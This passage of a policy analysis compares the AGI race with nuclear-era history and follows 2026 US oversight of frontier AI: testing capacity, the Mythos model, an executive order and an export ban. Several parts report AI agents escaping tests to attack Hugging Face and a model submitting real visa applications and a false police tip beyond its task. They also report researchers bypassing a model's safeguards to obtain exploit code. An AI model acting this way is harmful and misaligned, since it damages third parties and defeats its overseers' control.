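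Roosevelt's decision was still defensible, because wrongly assuming that Hitler had no bomb could have been catastrophic. But the programme continued after its original reason had gone. By 1945 Szilard, who had done much to start it, feared the use of the American bomb rather than a German one. An American AGI project that began as a response to China could similarly continue even if the US discovered that China wasn't racing, because by then the project would have money, staff and other uses.

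### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The group deliberately left punishments and the United Nations veto out of its report. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN on 14 June, addressed both. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that he wanted specific penalties for violations, decided by majority rule so that no country could use its veto to protect itself.

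The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto and objected that the Baruch Plan didn't prohibit the bomb. It abstained in the vote on 31 December, and the plan had failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy. Meanwhile, the Soviets continued their crash programme to build a bomb and the Americans enlarged their arsenal.

Among the explanations in Hatz's review, Zaidi and Dafoe point to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics, while Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. That suspicion was reasonable, because the Soviets would have had to give up their own programme and accept inspections and majority votes in an organisation full of American allies, while the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb.

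Baruch's changes made it easier for Stalin to refuse the plan, but they may not have determined the outcome. The Acheson-Lilienthal version relied on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, as Los Alamos National Laboratory points out, and Stalin was already building a bomb. He might have accepted a plan without penalties and then violated it.

Baruch's offer to Stalin looked unfair partly because of American strength, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to reach AGI first and then negotiate from strength. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. A country leading in AI could offer China a better deal than Baruch offered Stalin, for instance by sharing the technology's benefits from the start, but it would have to do so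 while its own officials were saying it was winning.

Zaidi and Dafoe also find the episode somewhat encouraging. Between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb led powerful people to seriously consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive. An AI disaster might do the same for a few years, so it would help to have a workable plan ready.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans concluded that they had fallen behind. In response, Congress created the space agency NASA and passed a large education spending programme. The case shows that Congress can legislate within 10 or 11 months of a public shock. At the pace of events in *AI 2027*, which treats Congress as too slow to matter, that would still be too late to affect the decisions of 2027.

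The shock also helped to convince American officials, mistakenly, that there was a "missile gap", a growing Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), in the years that followed. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concedes that the agency's estimates contributed to the scare, but attributes it mainly to the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight, which influenced the public, politicians and the estimators themselves. In December 1957 an intelligence estimate judged that the Soviet ICBM programme had an extremely high priority and might be a "crash" effort. Analysts argued about this for years, according to the CIA (1975). In RAND's "Two Moonshots", by contrast, the players learn of a Chinese crash programme, including its budget and deadline, in the opening briefing.

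The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* says the missile gap compared the missiles the United States had planned with those the Soviets might build, and calls the Soviet figures "reasonable, although erroneous". Where analysts lacked data, they sometimes assumed that Soviet engineers worked like American ones. For example, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* shows that an estimate of missile accuracy relied heavily on "US analogy". The armed services had budgets to defend, and Gresham writes in a popular history magazine that their views often prevailed over the CIA's until the late 1950s.

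In September 1961, nearly four years after Sputnik, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* made a "sharp downward revision" in the estimated number of Soviet ICBM launchers, to just 10 to 25. The new information behind the revision included reports from spies, intercepted communications, and photographs from satellites and aircraft. By then, two administrations had shaped policy around a supposed missile gap, and John F. Kennedy had campaigned on it.

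American analysts can download and test many of the best Chinese AI models, an advantage they lacked with Soviet missiles. They could not do this with a secret project. Washington could also underestimate China's progress, just as it expected the first Soviet atomic bomb several years later than it came.

### Three ways to explain a government's decision

To say that "Washington believed in a missile gap" is to treat a government as a single decision-maker. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) showed how much that can leave out. In October 1962, American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade and later put the odds of disaster at "between 1 out of 3 and even" (Allison, 1969).

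Allison's first model treats the government as a single rational actor that weighs its options. In the Cuban missile crisis, on this account, the United States chose a blockade because doing nothing would have looked weak and an air strike would have killed Soviet troops. A blockade showed resolve and left the next move to Moscow.

His second model explains decisions as the result of large organisations' routines. The Air Force couldn't promise that a strike would destroy every missile, which made the strike less attractive. The Navy had its own procedures for a blockade and resented instructions from civilians. Soviet crews laid out the missile sites much as they did at home, which helped American analysts recognise them.

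In the third model, decisions result from bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and influence. The National War College's *Theories and Models of Decision Making* summarizes one part of this model with the phrase that officials "stand where they sit", meaning that their positions tend to reflect their jobs. The Joint Chiefs wanted to attack, while the president's brother Robert argued against a surprise strike. The blockade was an option enough of the president's advisers could support.

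| Model | What explains the decision | AI work that relies on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational actor | One set of national goals | Game theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, most of *Situational Awareness* and RAND's eight futures |
| Organisational routine | What agencies already know how to do | Very little, apart from the playbooks that players in exercises found missing |
| Bargaining | Who is in the room and what they want | RAND's cabinet exercises and the 6–4 votes in *AI 2027* |

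Scenarios switch between these models. In *AI 2027*, American officials argue for months, but China mostly does what its General Secretary decides. Germany's uranium programme was muddled, which is a reason not to assume that a rival will act so coherently.

Neglecting routine is a more serious weakness. When a crisis begins, agencies use the staff, legal powers and plans they already have. The June 2026 ban on foreign users of Fable 5 fits this pattern, because the US government has long experience of keeping technology from foreigners and almost none of containing a rogue AI. A scenario in which agencies quickly do something new should explain who trained them to do it.

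Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of Allison's three models and concluded that all of them need "substantial reformulation". Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thinks the revised version of Allison's book still doesn't explain the crisis. One difficulty is that a president isn't just another bargainer, because he chooses who attends meetings and can ignore everyone there or, like Trump, do without the committees. The models are still useful as a source of questions about a scenario, even if they can't predict what a government will do.

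### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes five ways AGI might affect national security. It draws on a paper Mitre wrote with Joel Predd. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate in kind. It might shift the balance of power more gradually, as armies and economies adopt it. It might help nonexperts make dangerous weapons, or become an actor in its own right that people can't control. The race to build it might also make the world unstable.

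Mitre fears that competition over AGI could resemble the nuclear arms race, with the quest for superiority setting off a conflict instead of deterring one. Like Mueller, he worries that mistaken beliefs about AGI could lead a state to strike first. The feared German bomb and the supposed missile gap show how wrong a state can be about a rival's capabilities.

The comparison also suits the idea of a wonder weapon, though even the atomic bomb gave the United States a monopoly for only four years. It is less helpful with Mitre's other problems, because a bomb doesn't make an economy more productive, teach amateurs to build weapons or resist being switched off. Mitre also notes that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first. The bomb was an exception, since it was decisive in 1945 with very little adoption.

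Another difference is that AI is privately owned. Roosevelt's government paid for the bomb's development, chose the contractors and owned the result. DuPont, the chemical company that Groves asked to build and run a plutonium plant, resisted taking the job. AI companies raise their own money and want to continue their work. A president who wanted to control them would have to take control from their owners, who can sue, lobby and appeal to their customers.

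Those customers would complicate a secret AI project. The United States could hide the Manhattan Project without taking away any service the public already used. A government that moved frontier AI into a secret laboratory would have to withdraw products that people and businesses rely on, or let the companies sell weaker models while the secret work continued. If it closed a model to the public, a rival would learn from the closure that something important had happened.

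AI is also much easier to copy than nuclear technology. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that fission requires rare materials and complex plants, while AI models spread cheaply once their weights are released. Soviet spies could steal designs, but Soviet engineers still had to obtain the uranium and build the reactors. A thief with a frontier model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, so proposals modelled on nuclear controls concentrate on them. Chip controls do more to stop a rival from training a new model than to stop it from using a stolen one.

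Hatz accepts that nuclear technology and AI differ greatly but thinks the comparison is still valuable, partly because we can learn from finding that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. This is a fair defence of studying the precedent, but a weaker defence of proposals for a new Manhattan Project, because they depend on the original project's conditions holding for AI.

One of those conditions was a clear endpoint. In July 1945 scientists exploded a bomb in the New Mexico desert, and everyone who saw it knew it had worked. Truman knew within days what he had. AGI has no equivalent test, because people disagree about the definition and a system can be superb at programming but poor at other work. A president might have to decide how to respond while advisers still disagreed about whether a company had built AGI.

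## The record in Washington: how officials learn what frontier systems can do

Most of the briefings officials have had on what new AI can do came from the companies that build it, and officials who heard the same warning have drawn opposite conclusions from it. In many scenarios, by contrast, an expert's briefing changes a leader's mind and the government starts to act.

### Demonstrations, calls and intelligence

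In June 2024, during a campaign stop in Las Vegas, OpenAI executives Greg Brockman and Brad Lightcap showed Trump a preview of Sora, an image and video generator. Trump and Brockman used it to depict a golf course on the moon. Trump then asked what would happen if foreign adversaries used AI to impersonate him. The executives assured him that techniques such as watermarking, which labels AI-made images, could minimise the risk. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* attributes this account to unnamed people familiar with the meeting.

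Trump asked a good question, but the people answering it were selling the product. The account mentions no independent expert who could have told him that watermarks are often easy to remove. He could also learn little from a video tool about what AI might do to computer networks, which became the main worry two years later.

The administration has relied heavily on private conversations. In April 2026 it held calls with the heads of technology and cybersecurity companies, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in Wall Street leaders to hear how exposed they thought banks were. Bankers know less about AI than its developers but have more reason to dwell on the dangers. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by August the White House was working with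 companies on safety measures that it kept secret.

Public accounts mostly show the intelligence agencies as users of frontier AI. A person familiar with their thinking told Nextgov/FCW that they wanted secure code and AI that could find weaknesses in networks (*Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026). *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (Defense One, 2026) reports that they also discussed how such tools might help both friendly and hostile forces. The agencies' reports to the president on Chinese AI are secret. On 10 September 2026 Trump said the United States led China by about a year, which is longer than most public estimates. He may have seen better intelligence or been guessing.

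### What the testing centre can do

The Commerce Department's testing centre ought to give officials their own source of information. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its tasks since 2025 include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and checking foreign systems for back doors, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

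CAISI needs the developer's agreement to test an American model whose weights are secret, so it can examine China's open-weight models more freely than America's best systems.

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 left this arrangement voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. CAISI can't compel a company to do anything, but its parent, the Commerce Department, has powers it can use against companies that refuse. After the department used export controls against Anthropic's models later that month, both Anthropic and OpenAI behaved as if the order were mandatory, people familiar with the matter told The Straits Times.

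Testing shortly before release also comes too late for some dangers. Some of the AI agents that attacked other companies' systems in 2026 were unreleased models their developers were still testing. Agents are also hard to evaluate. Sayash Kapoor, who studies such tests, says in the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An evaluator has to check every step to find out whether the agent did something harmful along the way.

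This takes skilled people, and CAISI has little money to hire them. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, according to a Stanford count cited in Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. If CAISI spent its whole budget testing that many models each year, it would have about $170,000 for each and nothing left for Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the centre needed more resources and that experts could easily earn more in the private sector. A bill before the House would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

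The centre has also lacked a steady leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) found no public explanation for the resignation. The head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

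### A line to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move. A Commerce official said Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

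On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials with knowledge of the discussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

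Both could happen. A test result is more useful if it reaches the people making decisions, and in April some of them needed help quickly. CAISI's independence was already limited, because its staff worked for Lutnick, a political appointee who wanted a larger role in AI policy. The request is more worrying because the centre no longer publishes its findings. If a political office softened one, outside researchers would have nothing to compare it with, and Congress would have less paperwork to examine because the arrangement is informal. Cairncross left his post in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, so the plan lost one of its two intended supervisors within weeks of becoming public.

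The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISSI's budget, according to the Associated Press. (Delo puts the two budgets at nearly $90 million and $15 million, a ratio of six.) Both institutes are part of government departments and depend on companies to let them test their models, so the British institute's main advantage is money. It may also have a political advantage. In the FlowGPT exercises, ministers hesitated to act against a company they had funded. Britain released only one notable model in 2025, so its ministers usually have less to lose when an American model tests badly, though they also have less power to make the American company fix it.

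### What officials heard about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security vulnerabilities. The company said the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An Anthropic official told Nextgov/FCW that the company had briefed senior officials across the US government on everything the model could do, including its use in cyberattacks, before anyone outside the company received it.

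On the day of the announcement, Anthropic was briefing the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that an official would not say whether the company had briefed the Pentagon, with which it had been feuding for months. The feud made AI an awkward subject for Trump officials, according to Axios, so at least some had a political reason to avoid the company with the most information. By 14 April, Cairncross was leading the administration's response.

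An agency could be briefed on Mythos without being able to use it. On 21 April Axios reported that CISA still couldn't use the model, although more than 40 companies and organisations could. The Commerce Department's centre was reportedly testing it, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it. Reports did not describe CISA's access as imminent until June, according to Defense One (2026).

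For about two months, CISA knew what Anthropic said about Mythos but could not check it or try the model on the software that power companies use. The NSA, which breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, had the model before CISA, whose main job is defence. What American officials knew about Mythos in April 2026 depended on where they worked, whereas the members of a fictional Principals Committee all get the same facts from one briefing.

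State officials had less direct information. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, mostly repeats what Anthropic had said. It gives the date of the model's release to selected partners as 14 April, a week after the announcement, and warns that the centre doesn't guarantee the bulletin's accuracy.

The warning seems to have been broadly right. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank analysis, reports that both Anthropic's evaluations and independent ones pointed to significant advances in finding and exploiting weaknesses. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, some outside experts saw a major break and others an expected step in a worrying direction. IAPS notes that an earlier Anthropic model, released in February, was already a notable jump. An official who had followed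 the earlier models would have been less surprised by Mythos in April.

Anthropic also had something to gain. Publicly calling a product too dangerous to release is good advertising, and choosing who could use Mythos gave the company influence with banks, software makers and government agencies. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation of every American frontier company, which would also bind his competitors. These interests don't make the warning false. Software makers could check each flaw that Mythos found, which is much easier than checking a claim to have built AGI, like the one in RAND's "Two Moonshots".

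### Incidents that came to light late

Companies have more reason to keep quiet when their own AI has done harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

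Anthropic took much longer to discover that one of its models had submitted visa applications to the State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted that instead. It filed one application in May and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The company published a report the next day, which also confirmed that a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

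Anthropic learned of the May application after about four months, and the government learned of it up to two weeks later. Nearly all of the delay was therefore a failure of detection. Even if Anthropic had called Washington within an hour of finding out, the State Department would not have learned about the application until late September.

The White House concentrated on the second delay. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the force named no penalty for failing to comply. A few days later the force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing an incident-reporting process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

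No federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, according to Delo, although some states have passed such laws. The September accord commits its signatories to finding and fixing security problems but sets no deadline for reporting them. The force is not a regulator, though a company that ignored it would risk the president's anger, its federal contracts and perhaps export controls. Those risks may be enough to make the largest companies cooperate, but they leave unclear what a company has to report.

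A demand for immediate disclosure can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company that searches its records carefully will have more to disclose and will look worse than a careless one. By November, OpenAI and other companies had disclosed a series of agent breakouts, often weeks or months late and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. At that meeting, the task force discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Similar protection for AI companies would encourage them to search, though it would also spare some that had been negligent.

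On 3 December the companies that signed the accord agreed on measures that might shorten the first delay. By the end of the year they are to hire external auditors and announce how they will stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Auditors who can read the models' activity records could find an incident that the company had missed. But because the companies hire the auditors, what they find will depend largely on what the companies let them see.

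Foreign governments are in a weaker position. Australia received delayed notice of an incident involving the portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. The force told Anthropic in October that it expected "immediate and full transparency" towards everyone affected. That could help a foreign victim, but a government without a frontier company of its own has little leverage over an American one. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September has a related weakness, since neither government can report incidents that its companies haven't discovered or disclosed.

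### Whether the warnings changed minds

Congress often learned about incidents from public disclosures. One day after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Obernolte told Kratsios at the July hearing that the incident showed how urgent the testing centre's work was. The incident strengthened his argument for the centre, but he already supported it. He was the sponsor of the centre's bill and had proposed giving the centre $100 million at a committee meeting the month before.

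On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The groups asked for mandatory independent audits and binding government standards. Two days later Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced a bill to require reviews before release, which he introduced with a Republican colleague on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to their most powerful models, and the agency would have 30 days to evaluate each one, with a possible 30-day extension. If the NSA missed the deadline, the company could release the model, so an understaffed agency would in effect approve models by default.

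The November elections probably changed the outlook in Congress more than any briefing did. Democrats won both chambers, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats plan to oversee how AI companies disclose incidents. Members of both parties have also formed a House caucus that, after an AI failure, will gather facts from contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. The caucus would give lawmakers another source of information, but it has no power of its own to demand records.

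The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Trump announced the accord with the companies six days later. The timing is weak evidence that the briefing influenced him, because the accord relies on what he called "tremendous self-policing", which fits his earlier hands-off policy. The United States or China could veto any attempt by the council to impose binding limits on AI.

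The Mythos warning clearly influenced some people in the administration. Bessent and Cairncross supported stronger protections, while Kratsios and the former AI adviser David Sacks continued to argue that regulation would hold back American companies. They disagreed less about what Mythos could do than about how much regulation would hurt the United States in the race with China, so a better demonstration of the model's hacking abilities wouldn't have settled the dispute.

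Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, despite months of warnings and the summer's attacks. He made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic researcher resigned that week and publicly warned about the dangers of AI, according to the Associated Press. Companies and officials had already said most of what the researcher said in private, but the resignation made news less than two months before an election.

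## The record in Washington: disagreement and decisions

For much of 2026, Trump's advisers argued over whether AI companies should show the government their most powerful models before releasing them. Twice, officials who wanted more scrutiny had a plan ready and people from the technology industry talked the president out of it, according to news reports that rely mostly on unnamed sources. Between those two occasions, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for more than two weeks.

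### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

The year's first open conflict was over the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's AI for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which can keep a firm's products out of defence work, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, The Straits Times reported.

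The label marks Anthropic as too dangerous to rely on, while the act is for suppliers the country can't do without, so the two measures are easier to understand as bargaining tools. The Pentagon had a respectable argument that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. But a company can also decline to sell on terms it dislikes, and the buyer then usually goes to a competitor.

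The government kept using Anthropic's products; the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had Mythos in April. The feud complicated work on a framework for cyber risks and led officials to consider compulsion. Unnamed people told The Straits Times that, soon after Hegseth's threat, Vice President Vance and others suggested using the same act to make AI companies disclose information and work with the security agencies.

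### The order Trump cancelled

Anthropic's April warning about Mythos gave advocates of scrutiny an opportunity. A senior official called the model a "red flashing light," according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times. A White House team consulted companies and drafted an executive order. Early versions would have required developers to share their models before release, according to people who spoke to The Straits Times, but by the third week of May sharing had become voluntary.

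The White House sent companies a draft late on Tuesday 19 May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On Wednesday night David Sacks took the industry's objections to the president, Politico reported. Sacks had left his job as Trump's AI czar in March but still co-chaired a White House advisory council. On Thursday Trump called off the signing hours before the planned announcement, CyberScoop reported.

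Trump's public explanation was that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that. Sacks's part in the decision is less certain. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, told others that Sacks had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call, according to people familiar with the matter, and the decision surprised and displeased both her and Treasury Secretary Bessent. Several news organisations reported that Sacks intervened, but they may have relied on the same sources. *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) also gives Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a key role in the lobbying. Politico heard another, more trivial explanation, that leading chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony and planned to send deputies.

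Trump signed a new version on 2 June at the urging of Wiles and Bessent. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, described it as nearly identical to the leaked draft. The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), supports her description.

| | Early versions | May draft | June order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
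| Sharing models with the government | Compulsory, according to unnamed people | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access before other trusted partners | Not public | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who decides which models count | Not public | The NSA director | The NSA director |
| Commerce Department's part | Not public | The head of its standards institute is consulted | The commerce secretary is consulted, through that official |
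| Compulsory licensing | Not public | Not authorised | Not authorised |

Under both texts, the Treasury would set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The NSA director would use classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. Developers could ask about a model while they were still building it, and would help choose the trusted partners who would get it early. Some industry officials had wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

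Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said Sacks had made the framework voluntary, limited it to advanced models and, with Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, pushed for the language on licensing. All three provisions were already in the May draft, so either Sacks had won them before he got that draft cancelled or the source gave him too much credit. Of his reported gains, only the cut from 90 days to 30 clearly came after the cancellation.

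Those 60 days are hard to justify by the race with China. In September Trump put the American lead at about a year. A review that delayed every American model by 90 days would still have left about nine months of that lead, and developers could have kept training their next models while the government tested the finished ones.

### What the two sides feared

Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, kept in close touch with security experts whom Mythos had alarmed. Officials later examined threats to local water and power utilities, which also concerned Vance, and how AI could help someone create biological weapons. Early access is meant to let the government find out what a model can do while there is still time to prepare for these dangers.

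A longer window isn't always safer, though. Under both texts, the government gets the model before the other trusted partners, which include the companies that run critical infrastructure. If the government took all 90 days, a bank that needed the model to find weaknesses in its own systems would wait two months longer than under the June order. An official who cared only about protecting banks could reasonably have preferred 30 days, if the government could finish its tests in that time.

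Sacks argued that the companies were already cooperating and that a federal review could slow innovation and help China. His best argument was that a voluntary framework would one day become compulsory, since early drafts had made it compulsory and the vice president had floated using the Defense Production Act. He also warned that almost any guardrails would concentrate power in a few large AI companies, and said that product-liability and anti-fraud laws were largely enough to keep companies careful. But liability works only if victims can show whose model harmed them and the company can afford to pay, and neither would be certain after a large cyberattack.

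Both camps had money at stake. Sacks's venture firm had to sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings when he joined the government, and some officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. Jensen Huang, who also pressed Trump for light regulation, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies buy. On the other side, OpenAI supported the May draft, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the June order "gets the balance right". Farrell (2026) reports in *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* that OpenAI objected to the choice of the NSA and wanted the Commerce Department's testing centre to do the evaluations instead.

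Political donations don't explain who won. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump and organisations affiliated with him, and Altman repeatedly attended fundraisers with the president, yet Trump cancelled the draft that OpenAI supported. Sacks also didn't speak for the whole Republican coalition. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders had written to Trump urging him to sign.

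### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official told The Straits Times that Bessent pressed Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily.

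At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

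The directive didn't bar Americans, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Ten days after Trump signed an order that authorised no compulsory licensing, Anthropic needed a licence to let a foreigner use Fable 5.

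Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. When the company tested the Amazon technique, it found that several less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, China already had the capability that the ban was keeping from it. But the company was defending its own product, and the government hasn't published its evaluation. In the government's defence, the model had been public for only three days, and officials couldn't yet know whether the same technique would unlock something worse.

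Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after they had been in place for 18 days. He cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

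By then Anthropic had promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with technical staff to work alongside the evaluators and computing power for their tests. The company presented this as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, and some of it may have happened anyway. But with its best product offline, Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse, so the government probably got more from it through the letter than it would have through the voluntary order.

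Lutnick's motives are uncertain. He had played a smaller part in the June order, and The Straits Times describes the ban as part of his effort to claim a role in AI policy. The Pentagon feud gives reason to suspect that the administration was punishing Anthropic, and only Anthropic's models came under export controls. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. The Amazon report gave officials a real reason to examine Fable, but the public hasn't seen the assessment needed to judge whether it justified a ban.

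Sacks had warned that voluntary review would become compulsory, and within weeks companies were behaving as if it had. But the cause was the Commerce Department's older export powers, which cancelling the May draft did not limit. Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. It also proposed scoring each bypass by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use in an attack and how easily others could find it. Under such a standard, the Amazon report might have led to a repair without a shutdown.

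### A regulator with industry money

After the June order, Wiles, Bessent and other officials met almost daily to discuss the risks, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July added to their fears. Bessent helped plan an independent body to vet AI models. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for the brokerage firms that fund it. Demis Hassabis, the chief scientist of Google's parent company, pitched a similar idea to the White House.

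An industry-funded body could have paid for specialists whom the government's testing centre couldn't afford, and common standards would have replaced the improvisation of June. Many executives supported the idea, according to people who spoke to the Journal, but Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk did not. They asked who would choose the body's members and feared that it would give too much power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The concern was reasonable, because a company that helps to write standards can make its own practices the norm, though appointing independent members could have reduced that risk. Each of the three told Trump that he preferred the existing approach, and Trump didn't agree to the plan.

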